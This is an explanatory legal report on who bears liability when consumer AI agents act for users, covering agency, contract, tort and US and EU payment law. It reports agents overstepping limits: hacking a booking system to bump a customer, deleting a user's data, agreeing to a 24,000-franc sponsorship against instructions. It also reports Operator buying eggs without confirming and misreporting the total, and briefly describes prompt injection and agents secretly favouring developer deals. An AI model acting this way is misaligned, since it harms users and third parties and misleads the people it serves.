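# Who is liable when a consumer AI agent causes harm on a user's behalf

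## What a consumer AI agent is and who can be made to pay for its acts

A consumer AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions for an individual. It can buy goods, book travel, fill in forms, send email and negotiate bills. These agents reached a broad public in 2025 and 2026, and some have already harmed people. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that an agent in Australia, told to get its user into a sold-out fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer.

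When an agent's act causes a loss, someone bears it, if only by default. Solicitors Journal, a British legal magazine, notes that no comprehensive liability regime for AI agents exists yet. Lawyers and courts therefore use older bodies of law, most of which assume that a human made the disputed decision.

In this report, the user is the individual for whom the agent acts. The developer is the company or person who offers the agent to users, and the model maker is the company whose AI model the agent runs on. The same company is often both developer and model maker. A third party is anyone else the agent's act affects.

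### How one instruction becomes many acts

A chatbot produces text and the user decides what to do with it, while an agent can also act for the user. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of the academic literature on agentic systems (Raji and Bashir, 2026), gives the example of travel, where a generative system can write an itinerary and an agentic one can also make the bookings and check them against the traveller's other plans. If a chatbot recommends a hotel that closed last year, the user has a chance to notice before paying, but an agent may have already paid.

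An agent runs in a loop. The model receives the user's goal and whatever the system has stored about the user, then generates a step that other software can execute, such as opening a page or typing into a box. That software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which uses it to generate the next step. The loop continues until the task is finished or a rule stops it.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch post for an earlier product, includes the sample request "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". The request names no shop, brand, price or delivery time. These are settled as the agent moves through shopping sites, filters the results and prompts the user to log in. Nobody writes out the steps in advance. The user supplied a goal, and the developer built the agent without knowing about this breakfast. A claimant who wants to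 show carelessness will therefore usually have to point to a general design choice or a loose instruction rather than any single step.

What an agent can do depends on what the user connects to it. The big companies' agents run on cloud computers, each with its own browser, so they keep working after the user closes the app. They can log in to websites with the user's saved passwords. With OpenAI's agents, the user approves a login once and the agent stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a consumer-security site's guide to OpenAI's help pages. One approval can therefore cover many later visits. The agents can also make payments and send messages. An email that an agent sends from the user's account looks to the recipient as if the user sent it, which matters a good deal if the recipient relies on it.

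### Dots, Muse and OpenClaw

OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them to its $20 plan on December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots act without waiting for instructions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes, for example, a dot that catches an increase in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. Another notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

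OpenAI limits the riskier acts. US subscribers can have a dot check out through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature, but must approve every purchase, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Xcelcor notes that OpenAI requires users to take over from the dot to transfer money or change a password.

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States the same month, with a free tier. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that makes suggestions unprompted, negotiates for the user and asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. A second program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet and allows each proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse carries out lower-risk tasks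 without asking again if the user has authorised them before (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026)).

OpenClaw, by contrast, is open-source software that people set up and run themselves, and its safeguards depend largely on how each user configures it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said he wanted something more accessible than such platforms, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Expertise does not guarantee safety either. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email.

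Confirmation steps and action logs come up often in disputes about liability for these products. A confirmation step requires the agent to stop and get the user's approval. It can prevent a loss, but it can also shift the loss to the user, because someone who tapped "approve" will find it hard to argue later that the purchase was the agent's idea. An action log is the stored record of the user's instructions, the agent's steps and any approvals. Muse keeps what Meta calls a complete audit trail, and Dots have an activity view. The log is the most likely evidence of who approved what, and for Dots and Muse it is stored on the developer's systems.

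### Why nobody can sue the software

An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. Only legal persons, which are human beings, companies and a few other recognised entities, can owe duties, own property, make contracts or pay damages. Companies have this status because statutes grant it, along with the means to hold assets and appear through representatives. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that, in practice, AI agents can neither pay damages nor appear in court.

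Courts have focused on the people and companies behind the software. In a 2020 case about trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price, the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's. A Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The Singapore ruling applies only partly to AI agents because it concerned deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. A programmer's knowledge is a poor guide to what a language model will do on a website the programmer has never seen.

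California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still establish that the defendant is liable.

### Who is left to pay

The user is usually the easiest party to find. They gave the instruction and stood to benefit from it, and the person harmed may not know the name of anyone else involved. But a private individual may have little money and no say in how the agent works.

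The developer chose the safeguards and is more likely to be able to pay. For Dots and Muse, the developer also makes the model, which makes a claim simpler. Other arrangements are more complicated. Axios reports that a model maker, a cloud host, a company that customised the agent and the user might share responsibility for one act, and that open-source models make responsibility even harder to divide. Someone harmed by an OpenClaw agent may find that the developer gave the software away for free, that the model came from a company that had no part in designing the agent, and that the user is the only person they can realistically sue.

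A website or platform may have to pay if weak security let the agent do damage, or if the agent disrupted a service it owes its own customer. It can also impose losses on users. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

Payment law sometimes obliges banks and card issuers to refund a transaction the customer did not authorise. Insurers may pay under a policy held by the user, the developer or the victim, depending on its wording. Commercial guarantees also cover some losses. For example, Muse can pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe. Meta lists Link's protections as cover for lost or damaged items and price drops, no-fee returns, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. A user whose agent bought the wrong coat might get the money back without anyone deciding who was at fault, but the listed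 protections do not cover other people whom the agent harms.

Sometimes the wrongdoer is an outsider who writes a web page or email with hidden text that can divert the agent from its task, a technique known as prompt injection. OpenAI concedes that its defences reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. The attacker is liable in principle but often impossible to trace.

The victim bears the loss whenever no claim against anyone else succeeds. This can happen even when the victim has a valid claim, because few people will sue over a sum smaller than the cost of suing.

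### Three questions about one loss

Asking who is liable raises three questions that have separate answers, as a hypothetical case shows. A user tells an agent to book a lakeside cottage for a week in August for at most $2,000. The agent exploits a flaw in the rental site to cancel another guest's booking, then books the freed week at a non-refundable $3,000. The other guest pays $1,000 extra for a hotel.

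**Does the deal bind the user?** This is a question of contract law. English courts accepted in 1971, in a dispute over a car park's ticket machine, that people can make contracts through automatic equipment. It is harder to say whether the user authorised this deal. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's commands and settings could show express authority, and that regularly letting the agent do a kind of task without intervening could show implied authority. The $2,000 limit counts against both here. The cottage's owner, who never saw the limit, would reply that the booking came through the user's own account, and that a user who turned up in August would have accepted the deal even without having authorised it. The firm regards these consumer questions as unsettled. The standard American statement of agency law also requires an agent to consent to act for someone, and it is doubtful that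 software can consent.

The injured third party, the other guest, has no contract with the user or the agent's developer. Under the principle of privity, a contract ordinarily gives rights only to those who made it. The guest may have a contract claim against the owner or the rental site, but a claim against anyone else must be in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which imposes duties whether or not people have agreed to them.

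The most common tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The guest would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a foreseeable loss. A developer might have breached that duty by leaving out a confirmation step for high-stakes actions, and a user by giving an agent reckless instructions. Solicitors Journal suggests this may be hard to prove when the system's behaviour varies and nobody can readily reconstruct it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is more optimistic. She told Axios that a court could infer fault from the event alone, as it might when a self-driving car runs a red light. In her example, a traffic rule makes the failure obvious, which is nearly the case when an agent breaks into a booking system but not when it pays too much for a cottage.

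Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Common-law courts have imposed it on people who keep wild animals or carry out some dangerous activities, and some commentators would treat highly autonomous agents the same way. Critics reply that the rule treats careful and careless developers alike. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Product liability can also apply without proof of fault, but it raises the question of whether AI software is a product.

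Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to that person, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. It requires a wrong committed by another person, and an AI agent is not a person, even if it acts on instructions as an employee does. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and academics that published a non-binding statement on AI harms in July 2026, considered the doctrine difficult to apply directly to AI systems for this reason. An employer may still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI at work.

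The guest faces another obstacle because the $1,000 is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Common-law courts generally refuse to award damages for such loss in negligence unless the parties had a special relationship, for instance where the defendant had taken on responsibility for the claimant's finances. They refuse largely because they fear that one careless act could otherwise create unlimited claims. Agents mostly buy, book and send messages, so most of their mistakes cost people money without injuring them. This rule may therefore defeat more claims by strangers than any question about machine autonomy. Other torts, such as defamation, have their own rules on financial loss.

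**Can whoever paid recover from someone else?** Suppose the guest wins, and a court finds the user 30 per cent responsible and the developer 70 per cent. Under joint liability, the guest can collect the whole $1,000 from either of them. If the developer pays it all, it can then claim $300 from the user in contribution. If the developer is bankrupt, the user pays the $1,000 and has a worthless claim against the developer for $700. Many American states have limited joint liability, so a defendant there may owe only its own share. In that case, if the developer is bankrupt, the guest would get $300 from the user and lose the rest.

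The parties to a contract can override that division between themselves. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, including claims by outsiders, and a liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. If the developer's terms of service cap its liability at $100, a user who owes the cottage's owner $3,000 may bear $2,900 of the loss even with a valid claim against the developer. The cap does not bind the other guest, who never agreed to it.

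## An agent that agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos

In January 2026, an AI agent promised 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, on behalf of a user who could not pay it. The dispute does not appear to have gone to court, so it is still unclear whether the promise bound him. The case is useful for working through the law because the dispute was only about money and no outsider is reported to have tampered with the agent.

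Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny startup in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. One evening he asked his agent to arrange it and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report by Cade Metz, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event and texted them to try to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people Heyneman wanted to meet. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it also agreed to pay for a corporate sponsorship, against Heyneman's original instructions. When he told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros (about $4,600) to attend.

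The published accounts omit facts that matter legally. The Times did not print the instructions or the messages, and did not report whether the businessman knew he was texting with software. It is also unclear what the 4,000 euros bought. Hoffman (2026) reported in *An entrepreneur’s 13 hours in Davos jail* that Heyneman had paid 1,800 euros for a roundtable in Davos, which he missed because the Swiss police were holding him over a home-made device he had left unattended at a party. The 1,800 euros may be part of the 4,000.

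The agent was Tasklet, made by the San Francisco company Shortwave. Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, told the Times that a user might let an agent draft unlimited emails but require it to check before sending one. He also told CBS News that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust" and that his company does not yet recommend them for shopping. With a confirmation step like the one Lee described to the Times, Heyneman would have seen the sponsorship offer before the agent accepted it.

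### Whether the agent had authority

This analysis assumes for now that a court would treat the AI agent like a human assistant. The leading summary of American agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2006. Under it, a human agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, at the time, that the principal (the person they act for) wants it done. Because instructions never cover everything, actual authority includes implied authority to take the steps the task reasonably requires.

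*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant picks a $150 courier over rivals charging $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned price and the matter was urgent, so the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150.

Software has no beliefs, so a court would have to ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood from Heyneman's request. The businessman could argue that conferences often sell speaking slots as part of a sponsorship, and that authority to get the slot therefore included authority to pay for it. Desai and Riedl cite a 1999 case that helps him a little, in which a federal court in Texas held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and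 transport. But $31,000 is a lot of money for a tiny company, and Heyneman would be awake in a few hours, so a sensible assistant would have waited and asked. If the instructions the agent violated included a ban on spending, it had no actual authority to buy the sponsorship, because implied authority cannot override an express limit.

An agent without actual authority can still bind the principal through apparent authority. Here, the businessman must have reasonably believed that the agent had authority, and that belief must come from something Heyneman himself did, not the agent's own assurances. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone with the title, business card and email signature of a vice-president of operations. An outsider can rely on these for a large contract even if the company never authorised the deal.

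Heyneman's nearest equivalent was connecting the agent to his accounts. *Delegating to Machines*, a 2026 conference presentation on AI agents and the law, applies the same reasoning to a merchant who reasonably believes the agent has authority because the order came through the user's authenticated account.

How far this helps the businessman depends on whom he thought he was texting. If he knew it was software, he had reason to check before relying on it, because it was promising $31,000 on behalf of a very small company while the founder was asleep. If he thought he was texting Heyneman, the doctrine fits awkwardly, because he had no belief about any agent's authority. He would argue instead that a contract depends on how a reader would reasonably understand the words. Heyneman would answer that he wrote none of them. A thief who stole his phone could not have bound him by sending the same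 messages, but Heyneman chose to let the agent send messages for him and asked it to get him a speaking slot.

If the agent had been a person, the businessman could also have sued that person, because a human agent who claims authority they lack must generally compensate an outsider who loses money by relying on the claim. A human agent is also liable to the principal. Riedl and Desai note that an agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150 would have to pay the extra $50. Tasklet cannot pay anyone, so the loss stays with Heyneman or the businessman unless one of them can recover it from the developer.

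Heyneman could also have made the deal binding afterwards by ratifying it. A person who knows the material facts ratifies a deal by agreeing to it, or by behaving in a way that reasonably implies agreement, such as keeping its benefits. If he had gone on stage as a sponsor, he would probably have owed the full 24,000 francs. Instead he told the organisers that he could not pay. That is not ratification, but it was risky, because saying only that he could not pay may seem to admit the debt. Writing at once that the agent had no authority to agree would have been safer.

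His payment of nearly 4,000 euros does not look like ratification either. Under the Restatement, a person cannot ratify part of a single transaction, so he could not have ratified only 15 per cent of the sponsorship. More likely he made a new, smaller deal to get in. The organisers did not need to win the legal argument, because they could keep him out.

### The view that software is only an instrument

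The Restatement does not apply agency law to software in this way. Comment e to section 1.04 describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as for the malfunction of any other instrument. On this view, the question of what Tasklet had authority to do does not arise, just as it would not for a fax machine. Heyneman made the promise himself, using Tasklet, and everything Tasklet agreed to may bind him, regardless of the instructions he gave it.

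Courts dealt with a similar problem in the age of the telegraph. In 1887 Maine's highest court heard a case about a telegram offering laths, thin strips of wood, at $2.10 per thousand. The telegraph company dropped a word, so the buyer read $2.00. The court held the seller to the lower price because he had chosen to use the telegraph, but let him recover the difference from the telegraph company. An English court had ruled the other way in 1870, after a telegraph clerk's mistake led a seller to read an order for three rifles as an order for fifty. The buyer had to pay for only three, because the clerk had authority only to pass on the message as written.

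The Maine approach suits the instrument view. The user would pay the outsider and then claim against the developer, although the developer's terms of service may block that claim. The comparison is imperfect because the telegraph company garbled a message that a human had composed, whereas Heyneman never composed an offer to sponsor anything. The instrument view also does not always bind the user. An outsider who knows that a message is a mistake ordinarily cannot hold the sender to it, so the parties would argue about mistake rather than authority.

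### Statutes on electronic contracts

Forty-nine American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual, or with another electronic agent even if no human was aware of the terms. Under that rule, Heyneman could not have escaped the deal merely because he was asleep.

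Section 14 does not settle whose act it was. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so courts must look to other law to decide attribution. UETA's official comments lean towards the instrument view, treating an electronic agent as a tool and its user as generally responsible. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

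UETA's rule on errors, in section 10, would not have helped Heyneman. It lets an individual cancel after making an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on an automated order page with no review screen can use this rule. But Heyneman's own agent made the error, and he was not dealing with anyone else's electronic agent. The rule could even have worked against him. If the businessman had typed 2,400 francs when he meant 24,000, and Tasklet had accepted without giving him a chance to correct it, the businessman could have cancelled.

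The rule also doesn't protect a user whose agent orders the wrong thing from an automated shop, because it covers only errors that the individual makes. The result may change if the shop supplies the agent. *Delegating to Machines* lists the user, the platform, the retailer and the developer as parties whose agent it might be. Someone who makes a mistake while instructing a retailer's own shopping assistant is dealing with another person's electronic agent, and so may be able to cancel. Under UETA, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern errors outside these rules.

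In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that deals more directly with unexpected actions. It has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The user cannot disown the action merely because the outcome was unexpected. But the other party may not rely on it if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

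Heyneman could point to his instructions to show that he did not expect a sponsorship, although a court might think that anyone who lets an agent negotiate overnight should expect some bad bargains. He would also have to show that the businessman should have realised he did not expect one. That would be easier if the messages showed that software had written them, and easier still if they mentioned a budget. The model law starts from the instrument view but, much like apparent authority, gives weight to what the outsider could reasonably believe. It seems a better rule than either for a case like this one, since it protects a businessman who had no reason for doubt and denies the money to one who took advantage of an obvious mistake.

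### Mistake when a program makes the deal

*Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case, is the best-known ruling on mistakes by automated traders. In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange off from outside price data. The exchange's software then had to buy ether, a digital currency, for some customers at whatever price was available. It bought from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, whose programmer had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for times when data ran short. That was about 250 times the market price of around 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

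Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake because they believed they could trade only near the market price. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this by four to one. At common law, a mistake by one side undoes a contract only if the other side knew of it, and the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew. He had not known that anyone would be trading under a mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and the error would have been obvious to such a trader.

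In Davos one side was human, so a court could ask what the businessman himself knew. Heyneman's mistake is harder to identify because he was asleep. A court following the majority's approach might look at what he believed when he gave the instruction, which was that the agent would not commit him to pay. In Singapore, that mistaken belief would still not be enough unless the businessman actually knew of it.

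American contract law is more favorable to Heyneman in one respect, because it can be enough that the other side had reason to know of the mistake. But a party who bore the risk of the mistake gets no relief, and a court could well decide that someone who leaves an agent to negotiate unsupervised has taken that risk.

A court might also apply Swiss law, since the businessman and the event were both in Switzerland. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, a party who mistakenly promised significantly more than they intended is not bound by the contract. If their own carelessness caused the error, they must compensate the other side, unless the other side knew or should have known of the error.

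### Yao's sorting rule

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts work from the action log and classify the specific step that caused harm by asking four questions:

1. Did a human set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
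4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance because it was irreversible, had legal consequences or affected a third party?

If the step served the user's objective by a means the user had not authorised, Yao applies the law on independent contractors. If the agent substituted a new objective, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the old legal term for leaving the job for one's own purposes. In that case the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect. Crossing a high-risk boundary does not change the category, but it means the agent should have asked for confirmation.

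Yao treats the Davos sponsorship as an independent-contractor case, provided the log shows that the agent agreed to it as a way of getting Heyneman to the event. Under the law's control test, someone who controls how a worker does the job is an employer and is liable for the worker's torts, while someone who specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Heyneman asked for a speaking slot and chose none of the contacts, messages or terms. Yao would therefore hold the developer liable if it let the agent make financial commitments without spending caps or a confirmation step. A user who had knowingly given the agent blanket power to make contracts could share liability.

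This does not answer the businessman's claim, because the control test determines who pays for a worker's torts. He would be suing on a contract, where the issue is authority, and independent contractors often bind their clients. An auctioneer can sell a client's painting, and the client cannot undo the sale because the auctioneer chose how to run it. Yao's argument that a general request for speaking access should not authorise a five-figure commitment is persuasive, but it concerns authority and would be just as strong if the agent resembled an employee.

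The analogy is strained even in tort. Under the Restatement, having the right to control the work is enough to make someone an employer, even if they never use it. A user who can give an agent detailed instructions, or stop it halfway, may therefore look more like an employer than a contractor's client. The contractor rule also assumes a contractor whom the victim can sue. Yao has to treat the developer as that contractor, which may be good policy but goes beyond the existing rule. Yao acknowledges that the framework proposes how liability should fall and that nobody has tested it against court decisions.

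The sorting rule would be more useful if Heyneman sued the developer. The court would examine his instruction, the negotiation transcript, any approvals and any on-screen warnings to decide whether he had a real chance to refuse the sponsorship. The outcome would also depend on the standard of care the developer owed and its terms of service, which later sections discuss.

### Objections to treating software as a legal agent

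Some commentators apply agency law to software. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* uses the civil-law idea of an agent who pursues a defined goal within an authorised scope, using their own means and judgment.

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, think it is a mistake to equate software agents with legal agents. Software cannot consent to act for anyone, and they point out that it also does not respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Agency law relies on that threat to control human agents, who may end up liable for the deal, lose their pay or owe punitive damages if they exceed their authority. Desai and Riedl also worry that if the law starts to treat software as an agent in its own right, it may go on to give software legal personhood, which companies could use to avoid liability.

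They prefer to use agency law as a specification, a list of harms that engineers should prevent. In online shopping, they argue, much of the prevention already exists, because an agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation. It will usually have to use the seller's application programming interface (API), a defined channel for requests between programs, and provide an identity and a means of payment. A purchase above the user's credit limit will fail, and a bank can often reverse a mistaken one.

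The Davos deal bypassed these checks. The agent negotiated in messages, and nothing in the Times's account suggests that any payment system checked the promise before the organisers sought payment. Riedl and Desai identified this gap in 2025, noting that an agent may be able to make promises or negotiate before it secures a contract through an API. Their confidence in existing safeguards is therefore much better justified for checkout purchases than for deals an agent negotiates in messages.

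In both papers they also propose a duty of loyalty. A human agent must put the principal's interests first and may not profit in secret. An agent given $10,000 to buy 100 widgets who finds them for $9,000 cannot keep the difference. An AI agent could fall short of that standard without the user noticing. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the developer has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and never learns of the lower price.

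A company can build such a preference into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's request. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranked platform and developer instructions above user instructions.

Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user, except where that would break the law, and to disclose whom they act for. They present this as good industry practice that might also count in a developer's favour in court. Such a practice would give users much less than the law gives a principal, who can sue a disloyal human agent to recover the agent's secret profit. A user who overpaid by $25 would have to discover the cheaper offer and then find a legal claim against the developer.

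Disclosure might have protected Heyneman. If the agent had stated in its messages that it was an AI with no power to commit Heyneman to any payment, the businessman could not reasonably have relied on the promise of 24,000 francs. Loyalty would not have helped, since nobody has suggested that Tasklet favoured the organisers.

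## Unwanted purchases through a card or bank account

In early 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He did not ask it to buy any. He writes in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) that his credit card app alerted him a few minutes later to a purchase on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip, delivery and other fees brought the bill to $31.43.

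Fowler had given Operator his grocery logins so that it could compare prices. He had not considered that Operator could also use the credit cards saved in those accounts. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but it did not ask, and it reported the wrong total. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was making the confirmation requirements stricter.

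There appears to be no equally detailed public account of an unwanted purchase by one of the 2026 agents, but Dots still rely on the kind of confirmation step that failed in this case.

The Davos dispute was about whether a deal bound the user. With a card or bank payment, the money has usually moved already, so the user needs to know whether the bank or card issuer must refund it. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a desk chair for no more than $300, and the agent buys one for $900.

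### Debit cards and bank transfers

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the regulation that implements it, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

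A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50. A customer who takes longer can be liable for up to $500. Customers also have 60 days to report unauthorised transfers that appear on a bank statement. After that, their liability is unlimited for later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, points out that the bank must prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer.

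The user who wanted a $300 chair would bear the whole $900 if courts treated the agent like a relative who had been given the card. The purchase meets the definition's requirement that the agent lacked actual authority, but the Act excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this exclusion to overspending, so a customer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person goes over the agreed limit. Telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments would protect the user only against later purchases.

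The Consumer Bankers Association regards it as an open question whether the exclusion covers AI agents. The user could argue that it applies only to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. But if no other person made the payment, the obvious conclusion is that the user made it, using software as a tool, and a payment that the consumer initiates is not unauthorised. A bank could also say that the developer made the payment. The developer is an organisation, so it counts as a person, and the user gave it the card. The user loses under both of these arguments. The tool argument suits OpenClaw running on the user's own computer, while the developer argument suits Dots and Muse, which run on company servers.

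A narrower argument, that a grocery password is not a means of access to a bank account, looks more promising. Fowler gave Operator his logins to grocery sites, not his card, so he could have made this argument if a debit card had been saved there. The bank would reply that the password was all anyone needed to spend his money. No court appears to have ruled on this. Even a user who won the point would have to show that they got no benefit from the purchase, so returning the chair would be wise.

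The user has a much better claim if a criminal steals the card details from the agent and uses them, because the user never gave the card to the criminal. Under Regulation E, a bank also cannot increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless. Prompt injection is harder to classify. If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to pay a fake shop, the criminal never had the card, and the user's own agent made the payment. A bank would probably compare this to a fraudster tricking a customer into sending money, and banks generally treat such payments as authorised.

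### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The agent may well have had apparent authority, because the chair shop saw valid card details and an order from the user's own account but did not see the $300 limit.

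An Alabama appeals court decided a similar case in 1978. A man had lent his American Express card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the $50 cap on his liability did not apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card. The official commentary on Regulation Z takes the same position, so the user who wanted a $300 chair would probably owe $900 on a credit card too.

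As with debit cards, a cardholder who benefits from a purchase cannot call it unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone be a secondary user of his account. He could not claim unauthorised use, even though a third person may have made the charges.

Regulation Z also doesn't protect cardholders against small unauthorised purchases. Even if Operator's purchase of Fowler's eggs was unauthorised, the rule would have let the card issuer hold him liable for up to $50, which is more than the eggs cost. For purchases that small, cardholders depend on the more generous promises that card companies make voluntarily.

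For larger purchases, Regulation Z gives credit card users two further rights, the first of which is to dispute a billing error. The cardholder must write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Billing errors include charges for goods that the consumer did not accept. A user who refused delivery of the $900 chair could try this, but the commentary's example is a customer who refuses goods because they do not match the order, and the chair matched the order the agent placed.

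The other right lets a cardholder raise against the issuer most of the claims and defences they have against the shop. It generally covers only the amount still unpaid on purchases over $50 made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their home, a test that is awkward to apply to online shopping. This right helps if the shop advertised the chair at $300 and charged $900. If the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered at the listed price, the user has no complaint against the shop unless the agent's lack of authority means that no contract exists.

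One clear advantage of a credit card is that the user is disputing a bill they have not yet paid, while a debit card user is trying to recover money that has already left the account.

### Chargebacks and voluntary guarantees

The major card networks go further than the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, they have all promised cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions, and they also provide chargeback rights. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank takes the payment back from the shop's bank, which normally takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence.

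These protections are not well suited to purchases an agent makes against the user's instructions. The usual grounds for a chargeback include fraud, non-delivery and goods that do not match their description. The shop delivered the right chair, and if the user alleges fraud, the shop can produce an order from the user's own account. The no-liability promises also cover only unauthorised transactions. Wells Fargo, for example, limits its promise to "promptly reported unauthorized card transactions", so the outcome again depends on whether the agent had authority to buy. If the user wins a chargeback, the loss usually falls on the shop, even though it did nothing wrong.

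In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. The article also relays advice to give the agent a separate account with a limited balance. If that account had held $300 and had no overdraft, the bank would have declined the payment for the $900 chair.

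Agents might also choose payment methods with fewer protections. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for lower prices may pay through new systems outside the card networks, such as those for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Federal law may not protect some of those payments. The association's members earn fees from card payments, so they have an interest in this argument, but the risk is real. A user who cares only about the price of the chair may not notice that the agent has given up the right to a chargeback.

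### The same purchase in the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. PSD2 has no equivalent of the American exclusion for people who hand over a card. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card. The payer bears the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent in protecting their passwords or following the card's terms.

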